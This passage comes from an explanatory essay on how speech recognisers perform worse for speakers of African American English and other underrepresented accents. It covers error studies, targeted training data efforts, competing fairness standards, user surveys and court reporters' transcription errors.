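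The researchers then compared the sounds speakers made with the dictionary pronunciations of the words the system wrote. They counted the errors that coincided with any of eleven features, including reduced consonant clusters, weakened "r"s, saying "pin" like "pen", and keeping the vowels of "cot" and "caught" apart, a distinction most people in the region don't make. They also checked 200 errors by ear and on spectrograms, and found acoustic evidence of the expected feature in about 85% of those they had attributed to pronunciation.

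Pronouncing "cot" and "caught" with different vowels was one of the two features the paper linked most strongly to errors for Black speakers. The systems wrote "cot" when these speakers said "caught." The paper attributes this error to training data that came mainly from people who merge the two vowels, and so contained few examples of the separate vowel in "caught."

If that is right, a system's norm can match only part of the General American range. It would fit a speaker from Oregon who merges the vowels but not a speaker from Indiana who keeps them distinct. This norm could come from where the people in the training recordings lived, without anyone having chosen it. A system built on CMUdict would instead start with the two vowels distinct, since that dictionary gives them separate symbols. A developer who reports good results for "General American" should therefore test speakers with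 and without the merger.

The evidence that a separate "caught" vowel causes errors is weak. Across all four systems, only 18 of the Black speakers' roughly 6,300 errors coincided with one. The white speakers kept the "cot" and "caught" vowels apart almost as often but had only 9 such errors, so keeping them apart can't by itself explain the difference between the groups. The Yakama speakers had no such errors because none of them kept the vowels apart. To show that the separate vowel causes errors, the researchers would have needed to report how often the systems wrote "cot" for "caught" when speakers merged the two.

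The effect is probably small in ordinary use. The words in this test had almost no helpful context, and people from the West and the Inland North got similar results on the Sonos voice commands, although these vowels differ between the two regions.

### Sixteen systems in four years

Which features cause errors would matter less if each new generation of recognisers made fewer errors for everyone. Metzger and colleagues looked for such progress in the 16 systems they tested, released between October 2021 and November 2025, by tracking the gap between the standard and worst-served accents in each of eight sets of recordings.

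The average gap in error rate ranged from 9 points, between Irish and Southern British speakers, to 26 points, between Vietnamese and mainstream American speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. The gap fell reliably over time in only two of the eight datasets, the British and Irish set and L2-ARCTIC. In the British and Irish set, it grew again with each of the last few releases and ended at about its four-year average. In L2-ARCTIC, even the system that was most accurate for Vietnamese speakers had an error rate 10 points higher for them than for mainstream Americans.

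Progress was uneven partly because some later systems were much worse than earlier ones. Meta's MMS, which covers more than a thousand languages, was released in May 2023, five months after the second large version of Whisper. For speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, its error rate was 45 points higher than Whisper's on one list of short English sentences and 65 points higher on another. Metzger and colleagues averaged the increase in error rate over every case in which a later system did worse than an earlier one. The average increase was larger for the worst-served accent in all eight sets, and reliably so in six. On the second list of sentences, it was 14.1 points for Nkore speakers and 2.7 for mainstream Americans.

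A newer system can also make errors that its leaderboard rank doesn't reflect. An early Whisper model correctly transcribed a Nkore speaker's "the salt shaker is empty", but NVIDIA's Canary, which the paper describes as the top multilingual system on a public leaderboard, transcribed it as "the sword sheikah is empty".

These results show that accent gaps don't close automatically, but they don't show that the gaps have stayed the same. With only 16 systems, the correlation between release date and gap has to be stronger than about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the test would miss a moderate decline. Release order is also a poor measure of progress, because the systems come from different companies with different aims. For example, MMS came out after Whisper, but few people who were happy with Whisper's English transcripts would have switched to it.

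The bigger limitation for AAE is that the poorly served groups, apart from the British and Irish speakers, had all learned English as a second language. A Vietnamese speaker's accent reflects the sounds of Vietnamese, whereas most AAE speakers grew up with English. The gap for AAE could therefore have narrowed over those four years while the others stayed wide, or the reverse.

### Larger models

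In *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Roll and Graham examined the effect of model size by comparing ten models, including six versions of Whisper, on native speakers and learners of English. As the models became larger and more accurate for native speakers, the relative gap for learners widened, from 244% for the smallest Whisper to 504% for the medium one. Those percentages combine different recordings for the two groups, and some of the learners were taking language tests.

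On the Speech Accent Archive, where everyone reads the same paragraph, native speakers' error rate fell from 3.6% with the smallest Whisper model to 0.9% with the large one, and learners' fell from 11.9% to 4.2%. The relative gap grew from 231% to 367%, but this looks less alarming because the absolute gap shrank from 8.3 percentage points to 3.3.

Larger models seem to serve Black Americans better by both measures, at least on short commands. Ginjala and colleagues divided the error rate for Black speakers, always the worst-served group in Fair-Speech, by the rate for the best-served group. The ratio fell from 4.0 in the small version of Whisper to 3.1 in the large one, from 3.7 to 3.0 in the Qwen3 family, and from 2.5 to 2.3 in the Granite family. An old wav2vec 2.0 model had a lower ratio, 1.6, but only because it did badly for every group. It got 42% of Black speakers' words wrong, five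 times the rate of the larger Qwen3 model.

Mojarad and Tang's results for conversation are less encouraging. The larger wav2vec 2.0 model had an overall error rate 5.8 points lower than the smaller one, but a missing "is" (a null copula) added 13.0 points, compared with 11.1 for the smaller model. Training Kaldi on ten times as much data lowered its overall error rate by 1.1 points, but the increase from a null copula was larger. The differences between these increases could be chance, but they don't suggest that a larger model or more training data alone removes the problem. A larger model may recognise clear speech better and still tend to predict a verb where AAE doesn't need one.

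Nobody has published the same feature-by-feature test for the largest current systems, so it's unclear whether they handle AAE grammar better or just make fewer errors on the surrounding words.

### Training on more AAE

Developers can also try to reduce the gap directly by changing the training data. Google had trained its recogniser for short spoken searches on very little speech that resembled AAE. Only 5% of the transcribed training data came from southern states, and software classified only 2% of that southern speech as AAE. Google had some interviews and videos with AAE speakers, but these sound quite different from spoken searches.

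Garg, Huo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English with Audio Classification*, trained a classifier to distinguish AAE from other English, using long recordings from CORAAL (about 20 hours) and YouTube (23 hours) as examples of AAE. They ran it on short, anonymised voice searches, combined its scores with rough locations, and selected 8.4 million utterances, 1.8% of the company's collection of untranscribed searches. A larger recogniser transcribed them, and the team further trained the smaller production-style model on the results.

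| Test | AAE before | AAE after | Mainstream before | Mainstream after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern AAE and mainstream searches | 6.5% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Searches from the 70 largest metropolitan areas | 6.6% | 6.4% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Identical two- and three-word phrases | 2.1% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

On the main test, the relative gap fell from 25% to 15.4%, and the absolute gap from 1.3 points to 0.8, without worsening results for mainstream speakers. The improvement on identical phrases suggests that the model got better at AAE pronunciation, and the team saw it recognise more consonant clusters correctly. But the gap on those phrases narrowed partly because results for mainstream speakers got slightly worse.

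The experiment also shows that a smaller gap can come with higher error rates for both groups. When the team used only the southern recordings for the extra training, the relative gap fell further, to 10.9%, but the error rates were 6.1% for AAE and 5.5% for mainstream speech, both higher than when the team used all the selected recordings.

The same classifier chose the training and test recordings, so the improvement may be limited to AAE that the classifier can detect. It found 95% of the AAE in 100 hand-checked searches, but only 31% in the full labelled set. Speech that it missed would have been absent from both the AAE training data and the AAE test. Using a recogniser to transcribe the training data is also a risk, because if the recogniser adds "is" to "she happy", the smaller model will learn to add it too.

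Google and Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, have since tried to collect better recordings. *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices* (Heldreth, 2023) announced the project in September 2023. The team held community events in several cities and invited attendees to record themselves over three weeks. Howard University later released 600 hours of AAE from 32 states. The team wanted natural speech because many Black users have learned to change how they talk to voice products, so AAE is hard to find in the companies' own recordings. Garg and colleagues' method would have the same difficulty because it can select only from what people have said to Google.

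Howard owns the data and decides who may use it. The first release was only for researchers and institutions at historically Black colleges and universities, although Google may use it to improve its products. Howard's announcement gives no error rates from before and after training, so it doesn't show how much the recordings help. It also doesn't explain how transcribers treated features such as the null copula. If they wrote "she is happy" for "she happy", a recogniser trained on these recordings could learn the accent and still get the grammar wrong.

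## Whether the gap is a fairness failure

A gap in error rates shows that a recogniser works better for one group than for another. Whether the gap is unfair depends on what developers owe their users. Researchers hold different views on this, often without stating them, so they can disagree about whether the same recogniser is fair.

### Five ways a gap could be unfair

The simplest standard is equal error rates. Herron and colleagues call a recogniser fair to a group if the group's error rate doesn't differ significantly from the dataset's average. The five commercial systems in the 2020 study would clearly have failed, and most systems tested since also do worse for Black speakers. But a recogniser can meet this definition just because the study was small, since small studies can detect only very large gaps.

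A second standard requires equal error rates among people who are alike in other respects. Herron and colleagues imagine a test set in which, by chance, 1 in 20 men but only 1 in 100 women have Parkinson's disease, which makes speech harder to recognise. The men would have a higher error rate even if the system handled healthy men and women equally well. Comparing people in similar health would remove this misleading gap. The gap for Black speakers in Fair-Speech remained after a check of this kind. But the dataset doesn't record dialect, so nobody knows whether the gap would remain among people who also speak similar dialects.

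Whatever the gap, whether the transcripts are good enough for everyone depends on what people use them for. An error rate of 7% might be acceptable in a shopping list but not in a prescription. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a 2026 review of software for clinical notes, cites an evaluation in which machine-written notes had an error rate of about 7.4%, compared with 0.4% for professional transcription. Many of the machine's errors mattered clinically, such as wrong drug names.

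By Koenecke and colleagues' rough limit of a 50% error rate, the 2020 systems failed on 23% of Black speakers' snippets and hardly any of the white speakers'. A much stricter limit would have made the systems look more equal, because they would have failed most people in both groups. Such a limit would also make systems look more equal on the home-visit conversations that Zolnoori and colleagues studied, where even the most accurate of the four systems had an average error rate of 59% and so was unfit for unsupervised use with any patient.

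A fourth standard is whether developers could have prevented the gap with reasonable effort. Outsiders can rarely judge this because companies keep their training data private. Amazon's speech team gave an unusual amount of detail in *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022). The team looked for groups of American ZIP codes that the company's voice assistant served badly, and settled on 431 where at least 75% of residents shared one demographic characteristic, which the paper doesn't name. The baseline model's error rate was 56% higher there than elsewhere.

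Those ZIP codes supplied only 0.8% of the training data, but this is weak evidence of neglect because they also accounted for only about 1% of the hours people spent talking to the assistant. Amazon had sampled its customers roughly in proportion to their use, which left a small group with too little data. The team then narrowed the gap in two ways, neither of which needed new human transcripts. Raising the group's share of the training data to 9% cut the gap to 46%, and adding an input that showed whether a recording came from one of the 431 ZIP codes cut it to 38.5%. Part of the gap was therefore avoidable, at least for a company of Amazon's size.

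The last standard is equal respect for speakers. Whether a developer has met it depends on why the gap exists and what the developer does after learning about it, so an error rate isn't enough to settle the question.

### How the scores can disagree

Suppose a company must choose between two recognisers, and its customers fall into two groups of equal size.

| | System A | System B | Better system |
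|---|---|---|---|
| First group's error rate | 5% | 8% | A |
| Second group's error rate | 10% | 9% | B |
| Average error rate | 7.5% | 8.5% | A |
| Gap between groups | 5 points | 1 point | B |
| Error rate for the worst-served group | 10% | 9% | B |

Switching from system A to system B adds 30 errors per thousand words for the first group and removes 10 for the second. A company that wants the fewest errors overall should therefore choose A unless the second group makes up at least three quarters of its customers. A company that gives priority to the customers it serves worst should choose B, even if its overall error rate is higher.

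B does better here on both the gap and the worst-group score, but the two measures can rank systems differently. A third system that got 12% of words wrong for everyone would have no gap, yet both groups would be worse off with it than with A or B. Equal error rates aren't enough for fairness, because a developer could achieve them by making the product worse for the people it serves well.

This happens with real systems too. Going by the Fair-Speech results, a Black customer choosing between Qwen3 and Whisper large-v3 for short commands would be better off with Qwen3, although its racial gap is larger.

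### Unfair to Black speakers, or weak on a dialect?

In the 2020 study, errors rose with dialect density, and error rates for Black speakers in Rochester were nearly as low as those for white Californians. If dialect explained the whole racial gap, it would be unclear whether the recogniser was unfair to Black people or only bad at a dialect.

A hypothetical recogniser gets 25% of words wrong for speakers who use many AAE features and 10% wrong for everyone else. Among its users, 60% of Black speakers and 2% of white speakers use many AAE features. The error rate is then 19% for Black speakers and 10.3% for white speakers, a gap of nearly 9 points, even though there is no gap between Black and white speakers of the same dialect.

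One answer is that the system is only weak on a dialect. It responds to sounds and word order, and it would do just as badly for a white person who grew up speaking AAE. Calling the problem racial also wrongly includes Black speakers who use few AAE features and get good transcripts. It could lead to the wrong remedy, too, because a company could recruit hundreds of these speakers and report a more diverse training set without helping AAE speakers.

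The other answer is that the system is unfair to Black people, because race and dialect are linked outside the test set too. The test set in the Parkinson's disease example happened to include too many men who were ill, but Black Americans are more likely than white Americans to speak AAE wherever one samples them, for reasons that go back to slavery and segregation. Controlling for dialect therefore removes one of the main ways race affects how people talk. Herron and colleagues make a similar point about wording. They think giving everyone comparable sentences is right when a study is about voices alone, but misleading when groups talk differently in real life and the study is meant to estimate the bias those groups face.

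A US federal court faced a version of this question in 1979. *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) recounts the case of eleven African American children in Ann Arbor, Michigan, whose school had wrongly placed them in special education because teachers and standardised tests failed to recognise their command of English. The court found that the school had broken the law by failing to recognise their dialect, and it ordered the district to design teaching methods that took account of African American English.

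The two answers conflict less than they seem to. Engineers need the controlled comparison to find out what causes the errors. Someone deciding whether a product is acceptable in a clinic needs the uncontrolled one, because patients will speak in their own dialects. If most of the extra errors fall on Black patients, the software works less well for them, even if it would also misunderstand a white person who spoke the same way.

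The supposition was also generous to the recognisers, because nobody has shown that dialect explains the whole gap.

### Disrespect and lost time

*Fairness of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Choi and Choi, 2025) gives the fullest philosophical argument that the gap is unfair. It distinguishes discrimination in the neutral sense of sorting, which every recogniser must do to turn sounds into words, from wrongful discrimination. It argues that sorting becomes wrongful when it disrespects people by signalling that their voices are less worthy of accurate recognition. Its example is a system that is consistently 95% accurate for standard dialects and 70% accurate for AAE.

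The argument is that recognisers generalise from whatever speech is most common in the training data, so their errors concentrate on people who talk differently and can't easily change how they talk. Choi and Choi place accent somewhere between race, which nobody can change, and traits such as education, which people can change only with difficulty and which often stand in for race or class. Many speakers of stigmatised dialects have also already lost out at school or work because of how they talk. Recognition errors add to these disadvantages, an effect the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman calls "compounding injustice". The argument doesn't depend on anyone having meant harm.

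Choi and Choi also think that error rates don't capture a burden particular to speech, which they call "temporal taxation". Two people may both order a pizza by voice, but one takes 30 seconds and the other takes three minutes because of repetitions. A study that counted only completed orders would find no difference. Repeated failures also break up what people are trying to say. A caller who would normally explain a billing problem as a story may end up saying single words, and the conversation can't move on until the machine accepts them.

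Their figures for lost time are estimates, since they did not time anyone. They assume that each error takes 10 to 15 seconds to notice and correct, and conclude that an AAE speaker could lose an extra two or three minutes on a five-minute call. That implies about 12 extra corrections per call, which seems high, because people leave many errors uncorrected, such as a missing "the". They also say that someone with 20 voice interactions a day might lose 30 to 45 minutes a day, or over 180 hours a year, but reaching 180 hours requires losing the full 45 minutes on each of 240 working days. The idea is still good, and researchers could test it by giving people the same task and timing them.

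The claim about disrespect is harder to assess. Recognisers also do systematically and persistently worse on children, but few people would call that disrespectful. So a gap of 25 points can't show disrespect by itself, and the argument has to depend largely on the history of stigma. Since a recogniser has no opinions about people, any disrespect must lie in what people do. Choi and Choi name some relevant conduct: collecting data mainly from standard dialects, not publishing results for different groups, and leaving the speakers to adapt.

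On that reading, the charge of unfairness fits some developers better than others. The Apple supervisor who reportedly dismissed AAE with a remark about "the premium market" made a deliberate choice. A student who trains a model on LibriSpeech because it is free made no such choice, though the student's model may have the larger gap.

Choi and Choi want the law to treat dialect somewhat as it treats access to buildings. A building should have a ramp before anyone in a wheelchair asks for one, and in their view a recogniser should handle different dialects from the start. They also propose that audits of hiring software, which New York City already requires, measure how much extra time and effort different groups need.

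### What users say about the errors

Two studies asked people about using speech recognisers that misunderstand them. Mengesha and colleagues, who included researchers at Google, had 30 African Americans keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology. Participants sent in short videos and answered questions about what had gone wrong and how they felt.

Twenty-eight of the 30 participants said they had changed how they spoke to get better results. When errors happened, 77% felt frustrated and about half felt angry. One young woman from Baltimore said the technology didn't feel inclusive "when I have to change how I speak and who I am".

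These percentages can't describe Black users in general. The team screened 1,865 people by survey and chose 30 participants, all of whom had experienced errors and believed the way they spoke was the cause. Many of them would be expected to report changing their speech. The study also had no comparison group, and most people have been annoyed by a voice assistant. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that other users might experience some errors, such as calling the wrong contact, just as often.

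Participants also disagreed about the role of race. Of the 28 who answered, 54% agreed that they had to modify their speech because the technology doesn't understand people from their racial group, but 28% strongly disagreed. Only six of the 30 said their racial identity came to mind when errors occurred. The diaries are good evidence that some Black users experience errors as a judgement on who they are, but not good evidence of how many do.

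The second study is larger and covers more dialects. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed or interviewed people at four American sites between July 2023 and August 2025. They recruited 494 people and kept the 215 who had the right background and nearly complete answers. All 215 identified as speakers of underrepresented dialects and said they regularly used voice technology.

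| Site | People | Main groups | Felt excluded by culture, ethnicity or race | Stop using the technology when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 86 | African American | 44% | 48% |
| Gulf Coast | 61 | African American and French Creole | 52% | 36% |
| Miami Beach | 43 | Caribbean Hispanic and Black | 63% | 56% |
| Tucson | 25 | Native American | 72% | 80% |
| All | 215 | | 53.5% | 49.8% |

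When a system failed to understand them, 83% of participants repeated themselves. At the three sites that offered the option, 71% slowed down. A participant on the Gulf Coast described putting on a "white voice" for Siri, and one in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language". Several people blamed themselves even though they knew the system had not been designed with them in mind.

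Liang and Wassink describe the last column as complete discontinuation, but that can't be right for everyone, since all the participants reported regular use. Some probably meant that they give up on a task or on one product. The study also reports a gap between what people expect and what they get. Its evidence is that 81% expected a recogniser to understand them at least three quarters of the time, but nobody measured how often it did. Someone could be understood 80% of the time and still feel excluded by the remaining errors.

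This study also had no mainstream comparison group. The team recruited people through community centres, advertisements, universities and, in Atlanta, a conference of Black engineers, so differences between the sites may reflect who took part. Still, the African American sample in Atlanta reported less exclusion than the Native American sample in Tucson, which is a reason not to treat AAE speakers as the only people with a complaint.

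The two studies show what people do to make a recogniser work, which error rates don't measure. If 28 of 30 users change their speech, the errors in a company's logs will understate how badly its product handles their normal speech. The studies can't show how much more effort Black users make than white users. That would require asking both groups the same questions, ideally while recording how often the system got their words wrong.

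### What developers can say in reply

Developers can reply that they don't have enough recordings or text in AAE. Herron and colleagues describe collecting more well-labeled data as "both expensive and ethically fraught", and note that some countries forbid the analysis of ethnic minorities.

Scarce data is a better defence for a university laboratory than for a company with millions of customers. People also seem willing to provide data. In the four-site study, 75.5% said they would contribute voice samples, though one of them insisted on being paid. Even if scarce data may excuse a gap, it hardly excuses a developer for not measuring it, because testing a recogniser takes much less data than training one. A few dozen speakers per group can be enough to detect a large gap.

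The case against closing the gap is stronger when improving results for one group makes them worse for another. In Amazon's experiment, giving the model ZIP code information cut errors by 10% for the worst-served group and raised them by 1.6% for everyone else. Dheram and colleagues did not consider the increase significant. Suppose it was real, and everyone else's error rate had started at 10%. The worst-served group's rate would fall from 15.6% to 14.1%, and everyone else's would rise to about 10.2%. Because the worst-served group is so small, the average error rate for all customers would rise slightly. A company that looked only at the average would reject the change, even though it would help the worst-served group nearly ten times as much per person as it hurt everyone else.

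Whether the company should accept that trade depends on what the system is used for. An extra error or two per thousand words will hardly bother someone asking for a song, and 15 fewer errors may save someone else from having to repeat themselves several times. In medical dictation, extra errors for 99% of patients could do more harm in total than the change prevents, so the developer would have to find a fix that doesn't add those errors.

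Most developers probably meant no harm, which matters for blame but less for what they should do next. A restaurant owner who didn't know that the front step kept wheelchair users out did nothing malicious, but once told, the owner needs a reason to leave the step there. Speech companies have known about the gap for Black speakers since at least 2020. A company that has since released new versions without publishing results for AAE speakers can't defend itself by saying that it originally meant no harm.

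The strongest reply is that general progress helps the worst-served group too, and may help it more than targeted fixes would. If a new model cuts Black speakers' error rate from 20% to 10% and white speakers' from 10% to 3%, the relative gap grows, but Black speakers gain more in absolute terms. Withholding that model because of its gap would leave everyone worse off. This seems right for captions, dictation and other private uses, where people mainly need accurate transcripts of what they themselves say.

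The reply has two limits. First, general progress doesn't reliably reach everyone. Metzger and colleagues found that later systems sometimes do far worse on minority accents while remaining accurate for mainstream speakers, so developers have to check that the promised gains arrived. Second, when people compete, as in hiring, the gap itself does harm. Choi and Choi give the example of a hiring tool that transcribes video interviews. If the tool gets 3% of one candidate's words wrong and 10% of another's, it doesn't help the second candidate that last year's system would have gotten 20% wrong.

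By most of these standards, the gap in the 2020 commercial systems was a fairness failure. It was large, it left many more Black speakers with unusable transcripts, and better training data could probably have reduced it. The case against current systems is weaker for short commands, because error rates are lower and some gaps are small. The companies have not published the results needed to judge current systems on conversation.

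### Court reporters make these errors too

People also have trouble transcribing AAE, including professional transcribers. *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) tested court reporters in Philadelphia, whose transcripts become the official record of testimony. Certifying organisations require reporters to be 95% or 98% accurate, but their tests don't cover nonstandard dialects.

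Jones and Kalbfeld describe the experiment in an online article with the same title. Nine native speakers of AAE from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City recorded 83 sentences that the researchers had taken from real speech, such as "He a delivery man" and "It be that way sometimes". Twenty-seven reporters, a third of the city's official pool, heard a loud, clear recording of each sentence twice, followed by ten seconds of silence. They wrote down what they heard and paraphrased it in "classroom English".

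On average, the reporters got 82.9% of the words right and 59.5% of the sentences completely right. None reached 95%. In 31% of the sentences, the errors changed who did something, what happened, or when or where it happened. One reporter turned "He a delivery man" into "he's Larry, man". Reporters correctly paraphrased only a third of the sentences. The article also says they failed 77% of the time, which doesn't match that figure. Black reporters did not transcribe significantly better than white ones.

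The test was in some ways harder than most testimony, because the researchers chose every sentence for its AAE features and the reporters heard each one without the context a court case would provide. The reporters also didn't transcribe mainstream sentences under the same conditions, so the study doesn't measure a gap between dialects. The 17% error rate is therefore not comparable with the 35% for commercial systems in 2020, and it doesn't show that people transcribe better than machines.

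Misunderstanding a dialect can have legal consequences, however. Jones and Kalbfeld describe an appeal that depended partly on the sentence "he finna shoot me", meaning "he is about to shoot me". A judge claimed that the tense was impossible to determine because the speaker might have meant "he was finna shoot me". But speakers of African American English drop "is", not "was", so the sentence can only be about the present.

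Misunderstanding can also do harm when a speaker's words are on the record. *Language on Trial* (King and Rickford, 2023) examines the case of Rachel Jeantel, who was on the phone with her friend Trayvon Martin until shortly before his death. She testified for nearly six hours at George Zimmerman's trial in 2013, but the jury disregarded her evidence in its deliberations. King and Rickford attribute this partly to prejudice against the way she spoke, which a perfect transcript would not have solved.

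Human court reporters make errors too, so a vendor shouldn't have to match a perfect transcriber. A court choosing between a reporter and a recogniser should test both on local AAE speakers, and the software might be the better choice even if it has a racial gap.

But human error doesn't make the software's errors acceptable. The reporters fell short of their profession's standard, which is a reason to train them better. Their performance also doesn't show that AAE is too hard to transcribe. Linguists who knew the dialect transcribed CORAAL, and one white reporter in Philadelphia understood every example of stressed "been", as in "I been did my homework". That sentence means the speaker finished the homework long ago.

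Recognisers trained on human transcripts can also learn the transcribers' mistakes. When Amazon had three people independently transcribe each recording, all three disagreed on 26% of recordings from the worst-served ZIP codes and 17% of the rest. Dheram and colleagues suggest that the transcribers may have been unfamiliar with the speech, much as the recogniser was.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), the team behind the court study opposed bringing in translators for AAE speakers. They wanted certification to test court reporters on AAE as well as mainstream English. A court that buys transcription software could ask that the software pass the same test.
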